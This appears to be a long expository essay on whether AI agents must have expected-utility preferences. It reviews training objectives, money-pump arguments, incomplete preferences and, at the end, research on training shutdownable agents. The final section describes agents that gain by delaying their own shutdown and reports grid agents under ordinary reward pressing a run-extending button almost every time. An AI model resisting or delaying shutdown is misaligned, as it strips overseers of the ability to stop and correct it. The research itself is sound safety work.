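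The developer's preferences also violate continuity. The developer prefers W to X and X to Y, so continuity requires some mixture of W and Y to be exactly as good as X. Sending even a few requests to Y takes the harm rate above 1 percent, which makes the mixture worse than X. Sending none leaves W, which is better than X, so no mixture is exactly as good as X.

Only questions about lotteries could reveal these violations.

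### The average in the training objective

Even if the judge's verdicts contain no information about risk, the training objective has to treat risk in some way. A policy gives every response a probability, so it is itself a lottery over responses. If each response y has a fixed reward r(y), training without a penalty looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

J(π) = π(y₁)r(y₁) + π(y₂)r(y₂) + … + π(yₙ)r(yₙ).

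This is the formula for expected utility, with reward in place of utility. Ranking policies by J satisfies all four axioms. Independence holds because mixing two policies averages their values of J.

The best argument that training on a ranking leads to expected utility is that the gaps between scores determine how the policy trades off risks, whether or not anyone intended this. If A, B and C score 3, −1 and −3, the policy gains by replacing B with an even mix of A and C, which scores 0 on average. It loses by the same replacement if B scores 1.

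However, the same averaging also works for preferences that contain cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that can represent cycles. The method scores each response against the rest of its group on three dimensions and combines the results into one advantage. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 percent for group relative policy optimization with a Bradley-Terry reward model. An average in the objective therefore doesn't show that the underlying judgments fit a utility function.

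The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also complicates the argument. Suppose the starting model writes response A or response B with equal probability, and the two have equal rewards. Always writing A and always writing B incur the same penalty, while choosing between them by coin flip incurs none. The penalized objective therefore ranks the coin flip above both other policies, whereas independence would make all three equally good. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) instead treats the penalty as a limit on how far the policy may move. Policies within that limit are still ranked by average reward, so independence holds among them.

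### Scores that move with the policy

The rewards in the formula for J were fixed, but scores from comparisons within a group are not. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed that, leaving aside the penalty, each update of group relative policy optimization maximizes the average value of the new policy's responses, where a response's value is its expected advantage when compared with responses from the previous policy. These values are fixed while the previous policy is fixed, so the objective of a single update has the form of expected utility. The values change at the next update because the responses used for comparison come from a new policy.

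These changing values need not come from a single utility function, even if the judge's ranking never changes. Suppose responses are compared in groups of two, where the winner's advantage is 1, the loser's is −1, and identical responses get 0. If the policy gradually shifts from always writing C to always writing B, B's average advantage stays 1 higher than C's throughout, so the shift gains 1 point in total. Shifting from B to A gains another point, for a total of 2, but shifting directly from C to A gains only 1. With a fixed utility function, both routes would gain the same amount, A's utility minus C's.

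Small groups can also erase the sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 100, 1 and 0, and the policy writes each a third of the time. In groups of two, their average advantages are 0.67, 0 and −0.67, which puts B halfway between A and C. In very large groups, where Vojnovic and Yun show that the method divides by the overall spread of rewards, the advantages are 1.41, −0.70 and −0.72, so B is again close to C. When scores count wins, larger groups can't restore the gap sizes, because the judge's verdicts don't include them. As groups grow, a response's score comes to reflect the share of the policy's current responses that it beats.

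The size of the gaps between responses doesn't matter if the policy can always write the best one. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) reward each attempt by its share of wins against the policy's other attempts. They prove that if some underlying reward explains the comparisons, this process converges to the optimal policy for that reward. With a clean ranking and no penalty, the policy ends up giving the top response, whatever the gaps below it. The gaps matter when the policy has to make trade-offs, for example when the same change to a model improves its answers to some prompts and worsens its answers to others.

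### Trade-offs between prompts

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. REINFORCE, in its basic form, maximizes the average of p over all prompts. Group relative policy optimization divides its updates by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in large groups. Davis and Recht show that it therefore approximately maximizes the average of arcsin(√p). Both functions rise with p, so they rank policies the same way on any single prompt. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, for one prompt, the expected update is the ordinary one multiplied by a factor that depends on the current success rate.

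With two prompts, the two functions can rank policies differently. The table compares policies P and Q, first alone and then each mixed half and half with a policy that always fails. The last column shows the arcsine rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Average arcsine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 66% | 66% | 66% | 0.60 |
| Q | 100% | 30% | 65% | 0.68 |
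| Half P, half failure | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.39 |
| Half Q, half failure | 50% | 15% | 32.5% | 0.38 |

Average success favours P both times. The arcsine score favours Q at first but then favours the mixture with P, which violates independence. So the rescaling can break the expected-utility form even when the original rewards are clear. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain average success. They also point out that the choice of function doesn't affect the optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly. Vojnovic and Yun note that dropping the division restores the ordinary average reward.

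For filtered rankings, the trade-off between prompts is arbitrary. A cycle-free ranking of eight responses always produces the same eight advantages, from 1.53 for the best to −1.53 for the worst, whether the prompt asks for a drug dose or a birthday rhyme.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Suppose one available model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two others. The first model is better if the correction is worth 100 to the developer and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, but the second is better if the correction is worth only 0.1. The judge's verdicts on each prompt are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these verdicts must choose wrongly in one of them. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's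 own preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the developer does have a utility function, but the comparisons don't contain enough information to recover it.

Collecting more verdicts and fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't reliably measure how much better one response is than another. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose the better response, so it rates both improvements as about equally large.

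Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs, though nobody actually had to pay. Labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The first model was likely to do somewhat better because only it had trained on amounts of money. But the difference should have been small if the choices had already contained the same information.

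Trade-offs between prompts occur in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### Goals that extend over time

A further question for agents that act over many steps is whether a goal can be broken down into rewards for single steps. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of some reward. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They considered preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions.

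The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are enough to give every history a utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds to the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

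Take two possible histories, A and B, and put the same step t at the beginning of both. The axiom requires the gap in preference between the extended histories to be γ(t) times the gap between A and B. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step but not on what follows it. If γ(t) is 1, the agent doesn't care which of two histories gets delayed. Given an even chance of each, it is indifferent between adding the step to the better one and adding it to the worse one. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

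u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. They also formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

A ranking without cycles can still violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a user wants two examples, one from history and one from science, in either order. Both mixed answers rank above two examples from the same subject, and the ranking has no cycle. After the first example, the user prefers the next to be from the other subject. If the user would be indifferent between the subjects when given only one example, adding a first example creates a preference. If the user would prefer one subject, putting an example from that subject first reverses the preference. Multiplying the strength of a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't do either. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure,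 and the remedy is to let the reward depend on what came earlier.

Representing preferences that ignore the past may still take more than a sum of rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) considers agents whose preference between two continuations never changes when both follow the same first step. It concludes that they may need a second signal, which multiplies later rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that this condition on preferences corresponds to their five axioms with γ(t) allowed to exceed 1. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly from their theorem that writing a goal as a reward rules out values that can't be compared or traded off against each other.

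The fifth axiom is unnecessary when a judge compares whole attempts at a task, because the score can arrive at the end and depend on everything the agent did. A developer who rewards each step by looking only at that step does need the axiom. In both cases, the developer holds the preferences and the agent only receives the reward, a situation that Bowling and colleagues treat separately. Their axioms then determine whether a reward can express what the developer wants, but don't constrain what an agent trained with that reward will come to prefer.

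## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

The coherence argument starts from the agent instead of the reward. It tries to show that capable agents will satisfy the expected-utility axioms whatever their origin, because agents that don't will waste resources. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose preferences fit no expected-utility function will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
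2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently capable agents will look like expected-utility maximization.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). He thought it was hard to show directly that an AI with a complicated history would obey a list of axioms, and more convincing to show that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to find and remove its vulnerabilities, and he claimed as a theorem that an agent with none must maximize expected utility.

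Yudkowsky's conclusion in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is more guarded. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and proposes expected utility as the default description of an advanced machine when humans can't see its choices going in circles. He also calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs of one.

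The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can't establish the first premise, because it isn't about losses. Defenders of the premise therefore need to show, for each axiom, that an agent that violates it loses something.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs $500, but she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

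She starts with contract A, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap. She trades A for C, C for B, and then B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Similarly, an agent that pays one unit per swap ends with A and three fewer units.

The money pump works only if the agent prefers each option to the one it has by enough to give something up for it, whether money or something else. In Omohundro's version, a driver wastes time and energy going round and round between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley.

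An agent that looks ahead can avoid this pump. Suppose the academic knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. She can reason backward from the last one (backward induction) and choose at each step based on what she expects to do later, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. If she held B, she would pay for A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She pays $20 in total, for a contract she prefers to her original one.

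Gustafsson accepts this reply to the standard pump and proposes another pump that works on agents with foresight. The dean again makes up to three offers, but this time the negotiation ends as soon as she accepts one. In the first offer, the dean asks her to pay $20 for contract A, which she already holds.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
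| First | A, minus $20 | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

She reasons from the bottom row up. At the third offer she would take C over A, so refusing the second offer would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays to keep A. She could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers, but she foresees that if she refused the first, she would accept the second.

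If her preferences stay cyclic no matter how much she has paid, a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1,000,000 at the first step. She only has to prefer each offer to what she expects to get by refusing it.

Some other money pumps against agents with foresight rely on the doubtful assumption that an agent who has just chosen irrationally will still trust herself to choose rationally later. This pump doesn't, because the agent accepts the first offer and the game ends. Gustafsson's proof only has to assume that she is rational, and trusts that she will be, at points she could reach without an irrational choice.

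### Sticking to a plan

The academic could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision, even when she would like to accept. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to the whole course of action.

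Gustafsson argues that resoluteness is no defence of cyclic preferences. At the third offer, the academic would have to turn down C although she prefers it to A. If making the plan means she no longer wants C, she has escaped exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences. Alternatively, she may still want C for its own sake but also care about keeping to her plan. Gustafsson replies that her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply. His argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and not on earlier plans or lost opportunities.

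This may settle what is rational, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what capable agents will do. An AI that keeps to its plans loses nothing to the dean, even if Gustafsson is right to call it irrational. A capable agent can avoid the loss either by not having cyclic preferences or by keeping to its plans, and the second premise gives no reason to expect one over the other.

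### A pump for independence

Cycles are not the only target. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Yudkowsky uses this version:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people pick A in the first choice and B in the second, but no utility function fits both picks. If winning nothing has utility 0, picking A in the first choice requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). Picking B in the second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first inequality. The second choice is the first with a coin flip added before it, where heads means the player gets nothing, so the independence axiom requires the same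 answer in both.

These preferences contain no cycle, and they can follow an orderly rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Lara Buchak in which an agent gives the chance of a better outcome more or less weight than its probability. Suppose an agent values $5 million at 1.25 and $1 million at 1, and gives chances of 90, 50 and 45 percent weights of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.26. In the first choice, the agent compares weighted values of 1 and 0.875 and prefers A. In the second, it compares 0.30 and 0.325 and prefers B.

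Yudkowsky's pump uses a switch that starts at A. A coin flip determines whether the player gets nothing (heads) or plays choice 1 with the option shown on the switch (tails). Before the flip, the player faces choice 2 and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now faces choice 1 and pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved the player one penny after heads and two after tails.

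A player with foresight can avoid this pump too, because someone who expects to switch back after tails has no reason to pay for B in the first place. But Gustafsson has a version that works even on a player with foresight, and it can use the same numbers. The switch starts at B, and the player can pay a penny now to lock it there. Without the lock, the player will get a free chance to move it to A if the coin lands tails, and knows they will take it. Not paying therefore amounts to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, and the player prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million, even minus a penny. So the player pays for a gamble they could have had for free by not paying and then leaving the switch at B.

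The player pays the penny to guard against their own later choice, and a resolute player wouldn't need to. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) objects to this whole line of argument. It holds that if an agent cares about the riskiness of its prospects for its own sake, and not only about the final prizes, its behaviour in such sequences doesn't show that it is irrational.

The pump also establishes less than the full axiom. It rules out a strict preference that reverses when both options are mixed with the same third option, but it doesn't directly rule out one that turns into indifference. Gustafsson's argument against the latter kind of preference relies on transitivity and completeness, and completeness is disputed.

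For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person will pay some fixed amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and the same amount to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. That may be a poor bargain, but it isn't a certain loss, because the payment buys something the person wants.

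### Dutch books

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities as well as utilities, and in most real decisions nobody gives the agent those probabilities. Dutch book arguments are about the probabilities the agent comes up with itself. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens.

If an agent thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads and a 70 percent chance of tails, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. It then spends $1.30 to win $1, however the coin lands. Yudkowsky also works through a less obvious case, adapted here to trains. An agent puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and the chance of a late train, if it rains, at 70 percent. Together these imply a 42 percent chance of rain and a late train, but the agent puts that chance at only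 20 percent. Someone can sell the agent ten $1 tickets on rain for $6 and ten on a late train if it rains for $7, with the $7 refunded if it stays dry, and buy ten tickets on rain and a late train from the agent for $2. That person makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late.

The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell any number of tickets at a price equal to its degree of belief. Yudkowsky concedes that this is a bad idea in real life, because a person eager to take the other side of a bet may know something you don't. Dutch books also concern only beliefs, so the academic could have flawless probabilities and still prefer the three contracts in a circle.

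### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, which is directly about dominated strategies. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) proves it for a finite number of possible worlds, observations and actions. Each action has a numerical payoff in each world. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and may randomize. The theorem is that every undominated strategy maximizes expected payoff under some assignment of probabilities to the worlds.

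Suppose there are two possible worlds and a safe action that yields 2 in both. One risky action yields 1 in world 1 and 10 in world 2, and another yields 10 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. Neither risky action dominates the safe one, but a coin flip between them yields 5.5 on average in either world, so the coin flip dominates the safe action. No probabilities assigned to the two worlds make the safe action the best choice.

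The proof is geometric. We plot each strategy as a point, with its payoff in world 1 on one axis and its payoff in world 2 on the other. Mixing strategies fills in the space between the points, so the resulting shape has no dents. Through any undominated point, we can draw a straight line with the whole shape on one side and every possible improvement on the other. The slope of the line gives the relative probabilities of the two worlds.

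The theorem produces probabilities, but it takes the payoffs as given. An agent with cyclic preferences among outcomes within one world has no such payoffs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski sketches how to start from a ranking of actions in each world instead of numerical payoffs, but a ranking already excludes cycles.

An agent can also satisfy the theorem without considering expected utility. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that an agent following Wald's approach always chooses as if it maximized expected utility, though its preferences may violate expected utility theory. In the example, an agent that cares only about the worst case would flip a fair coin between the two risky actions, which is also among the best choices for an agent that thinks the two worlds are equally likely.

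However, the probabilities that fit one problem may not fit the next. Suppose the cautious agent faces a second problem in the same unknown world, where one action yields 1 in world 1 and 10 in world 2, and the other yields 4 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. To protect itself against the worst case, it picks the first action a quarter of the time, for an average of 3.25 in either world. That choice is optimal only if world 1 has a probability of three quarters, although the agent has learned nothing new.

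Neither choice is dominated on its own. But if the payoffs from the two problems are added together, the agent averages 8.75 in either world, while taking the 10-and-1 action in the first problem and the 1-and-10 action in the second would give it 11 in either world. So avoiding dominated strategies pushes the agent toward one consistent set of beliefs only when its payoffs are added across problems.

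### Changes of mind that nobody can exploit

An agent that pays for a series of switches and ends up where it started may not be exploitable. Suppose a traveller pays $10 to change a train ticket for a flight after reading that a storm will block the railway, and another $10 to change back when the forecast improves. Each change made sense given what the traveller knew, but an observer who can't see the forecasts sees only that the traveller paid $20 and has a train ticket again. Nobody could have planned to take that money without knowing how the forecasts would change.

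Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance and that the exploiter have no extra information, because losing money to someone who knows more doesn't show that the agent's preferences are irrational. Anyone looking for incoherence in a record of an agent's choices therefore has to check that the agent had the same information each time.

### Who offers the trades

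An agent loses nothing to a money pump it never encounters, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that any agent will encounter one. He assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He also says his argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects. Demski thinks money pumps and Dutch books are both seriously flawed as reasons to be coherent, because their hypothetical games differ from the decisions that agents actually face.

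The second premise of the coherence argument is a claim about real agents, so this gap matters more for AI than for the theory of rationality. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's work, points out that being exploitable in certain circumstances doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. Repairing a cycle also means giving up something the agent currently prefers. If the academic stopped preferring C to A, she would later pass up C in cases where she now wants it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely she is to meet the dean.

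Omohundro answers that evolution makes animals rational only in the situations that actually arise, whereas a self-improving system would consider all possible situations and remove any vulnerability it found. His example is a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours a day for a month. He says that if its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring.

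Training by reward resembles evolution in this respect, because it changes a model based on how it behaves on its training tasks. A cycle in the model's preferences lowers its reward only if some of those tasks offer trades that exploit the cycle and the model's score falls when it loses by them. For example, a model could prefer one email draft to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first throughout its training without losing any reward, if no task penalized it for swapping them.

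## Whether a coherent agent must be able to compare everything

The academic's preferences ran in a circle, but she had a definite preference about every pair of contracts. An agent can also fail to fit a utility function because it doesn't rank some pairs, even as equal, which violates the completeness axiom. Such an agent may have no cycles, in which case removing cycles would not change it.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

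In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, uses two examples to distinguish indifference from having no verdict, which are easy to confuse. An agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, so if we add a dollar to one pot, it prefers that pot. The same agent may have no verdict between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg.

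The agent in the second example can't be indifferent between the egg and the album. If it were, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, and it doesn't. Decision theorists call a lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap. The small-improvement test detects one by checking whether a small gain, such as the dollar, creates a preference.

An agent forced to choose may do so by flipping a coin, so one choice can't show whether it has a gap in its preferences. The test needs repeated choices from three pairs: the egg against the album, the egg plus a dollar against the album, and the egg plus a dollar against the egg. An agent with a gap varies its choice in the first two pairs and always takes the egg plus a dollar in the third.

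No single utility function can represent preferences like these, but several together can. Suppose one function measures an option's monetary value and another its sentimental value, and the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The agent then prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg, but doesn't prefer either to the album.

### What the cited theorems assume

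The first premise of the coherence argument is that agents who don't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for this premise and found that none of them states it. Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are about representation, not losses. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes the agent can already compare every pair of actions in each set of circumstances.

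Thornley also thinks Omohundro's argument overlooks completeness. Omohundro assumes that an agent whose preferences have no cycles must rank every option above, below or equal to every other.

Gustafsson's book uses a money pump to argue for completeness, and his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The dean's pump works against the academic even without that assumption, because she has a strict preference at every step. The case against strict cycles is therefore stronger than the case for the rest of the axioms.

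Some readers objected to Thornley's title. One argued that he had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify, and compared this to saying there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's theorem rests on assumptions. This reader used the term for any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property. Thornley replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem counts under that definition, but that the first premise remains unproved. He is right, because a broader definition doesn't turn the theorems into results about exploitation.

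The same reader also asked for something harder, an example of a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish. Another reader suggested three: a system that would need too many resources to work out a preference for every possible trade, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one that takes a default action whenever a situation looks unlike those in its training.

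### A money pump for gaps and a rule that blocks it

Call the egg plus a dollar A+, the album B and the egg alone A. The agent starts with A+ and gets two offers.

| Offer | Agent's preference | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A+ for B | None | Accept or refuse |
| Swap B for A | None | Accept or refuse |

If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with the egg but has lost a dollar, even though it prefers A+ to A and knew about both offers in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of pump. Unlike the pumps against cycles, it doesn't force the agent to accept the offers, because the agent's preferences also allow it to refuse either one.

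Thornley proposes a rule that blocks this sequence of trades. Under the rule, an agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A+ for B must then refuse to trade B for A, which is worse than A+. By its own preferences, the agent is no worse off for refusing, since it didn't prefer A to B.

The rule never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees all the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent would give up A+ only if the next step offered something no worse than A+, so the rule always leaves it at least one option there. If the rule forbids an option X because X is worse than A+, it also forbids any option Y that is worse than X, because Y is then worse than A+ by transitivity. The rule therefore never makes the agent take a worse option instead of a better one.

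The academic who sticks to a plan had to turn down a contract she preferred to the one she held in order to escape the dean. An agent with gaps in its preferences only has to settle choices that those preferences left open, which is the main difference between the two cases.

The rule needs one amendment, which Thornley accepted after a reader pointed it out. Suppose an agent turns down $100 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and the agent is then offered $90 for it. The original rule forbids the sale, because $90 is worse than the $100 the agent turned down. The amended rule applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier offer, so it doesn't forbid this sale.

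Gustafsson replies that the agent has no reason to refuse A at the second offer, because A+ is gone by then and A is no worse than anything still available. He also has a version of the pump that forces the agent's choices. Both arguments rely on decision-tree separability, the principle he used against resolute choice. Thornley answers that the coherence argument works only if advanced agents will follow this principle. That prediction looks doubtful, because an agent that remembers what it turned down has an obvious reason to use that memory when choosing.

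### A rule that also catches missed gains

A capable agent should take sure gains as well as avoid losses. Suppose an agent has A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+, which is A plus a dollar. If it keeps A because it has no preference between A and B, it misses out on a free dollar. Thornley makes this criticism of an earlier rule from John Wentworth's post *Why subagents?*, under which the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has.

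In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two speakers disagree about how much this matters. One argues that optimizing systems have a reason to avoid preferences that depend on their starting point, because such preferences make them pass up guaranteed gains. The other replies that real systems made of many agents usually avoid money pumps but take every guaranteed gain much less often.

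*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule that does both. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades, discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks any of the rest. If it still has a choice to make later, it avoids the plans it discarded earlier. In the example, the plan that ends with A+ beats the plan of keeping A, so the agent makes the first swap. It may then stop at B or go on to A+.

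Petersen proved that this agent never follows a dominated plan, whether it makes a new plan at every step, predicts its own later choices, or sticks to its first plan. The result also holds when chance events intervene, but if the agent replans at every step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent's preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

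This shows that the first premise is not true in general. No single utility function describes Petersen's agent, yet it will not follow a dominated plan when it foresees the sequence of offers.

### Whether such an agent ends up acting as if it could compare everything

A rule that depends on past choices may gradually make an agent act as if it had preferences where it has none. Suppose an agent turned down an egg for an album, and somebody unexpectedly offers to trade it a chipped egg for the album. It had no preference between the album and the chipped egg, but it must now refuse, as if it preferred the album. Thornley concedes that after a wide enough variety of choices, his agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

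Petersen put a limit on the effect. The options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare everything within a class and nothing across classes. If preferences and comparability are transitive and no chance events intervene, the agent may always still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. With eggs in one class and albums in another, the agent may still choose either the best egg or the best album, however many offers it has seen.

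Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why not subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences can still gain by completing them. They treat each of the agent's utility functions as a subagent that can veto trades. An invented example shows how the subagents could gain from a deal. A fair coin determines which of two offers will arrive. The first raises the money score by 3 and lowers the sentiment score by 1, and the second raises the sentiment score by 3 and lowers the money score by 1.

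| Plan | Average change in money score | Average change in sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept whichever arrives | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only the first | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +1.5 |

If each subagent has a veto, the agent refuses both offers, because each would lower one of the scores. But both subagents do better on average if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives. An agent that keeps to this agreement acts as if it had a fixed exchange rate between money and sentiment. One commenter on Petersen's post added that an agent without subagents could make the same commitment just by noticing that it would bring more of everything the agent cares about.

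Petersen's agent wouldn't miss this gain either, since its rule discards the first plan and leaves the other three. But each of those three is the best plan for some agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores. With equal weights, the best plan is to accept whichever offer arrives, and with a weight of 90 percent on money, it is to accept only the first offer. So an observer could describe Petersen's agent as a maximizer whichever plan it picks.

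Wentworth pressed this point in a long exchange with Petersen. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Someone who wants an AI that won't interfere with its off switch cares more about what the agent does than about which other plans it would have found acceptable. Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water will walk toward one of them, and after a few steps we can predict where it will end up, but it might go the other way if given the same choice again.

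After this debate, an agent still has a reason to have complete preferences, but only within a single plan. An agent that foresees many uncertain trade-offs does better with consistent exchange rates between the things it cares about, though the argument doesn't determine those rates. A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last would have to set the rates again each time, and it could set them differently.

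### Training a model to have gaps

An agent that prefers longer runs to shorter ones has a reason to delay its own shutdown, and one that prefers shorter runs has a reason to hasten it. Thornley therefore proposes leaving a gap in agents' preferences by training them to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this removes one source of resistance to shutdown, the preference for longer runs.

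In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. An agent trained with an ordinary reward, equal to the value of the coins it collects, learns to press the button almost every time.

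Their alternative reward divides the value of the coins by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run start out with equal rewards. It also reduces the reward for a length the agent has already chosen often in a series of runs. With two possible lengths and their setting of 0.9, the second run in a series earns 0.95 times the normal reward if it repeats the first run's length and 1.05 times if it doesn't. By the 32nd run, an agent that had always chosen the same length would earn about a fifth of the normal reward. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much coin value as it can in a run of that length.

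*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them on 200 unseen grids. It also applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that read about the grid and chose among five courses of action. Both studies measure neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two lengths. They also measure usefulness, the share of the available coin value that the agent collects given the length it chose.

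| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Simple agent, one grid | Length-discounted | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, unseen grids | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
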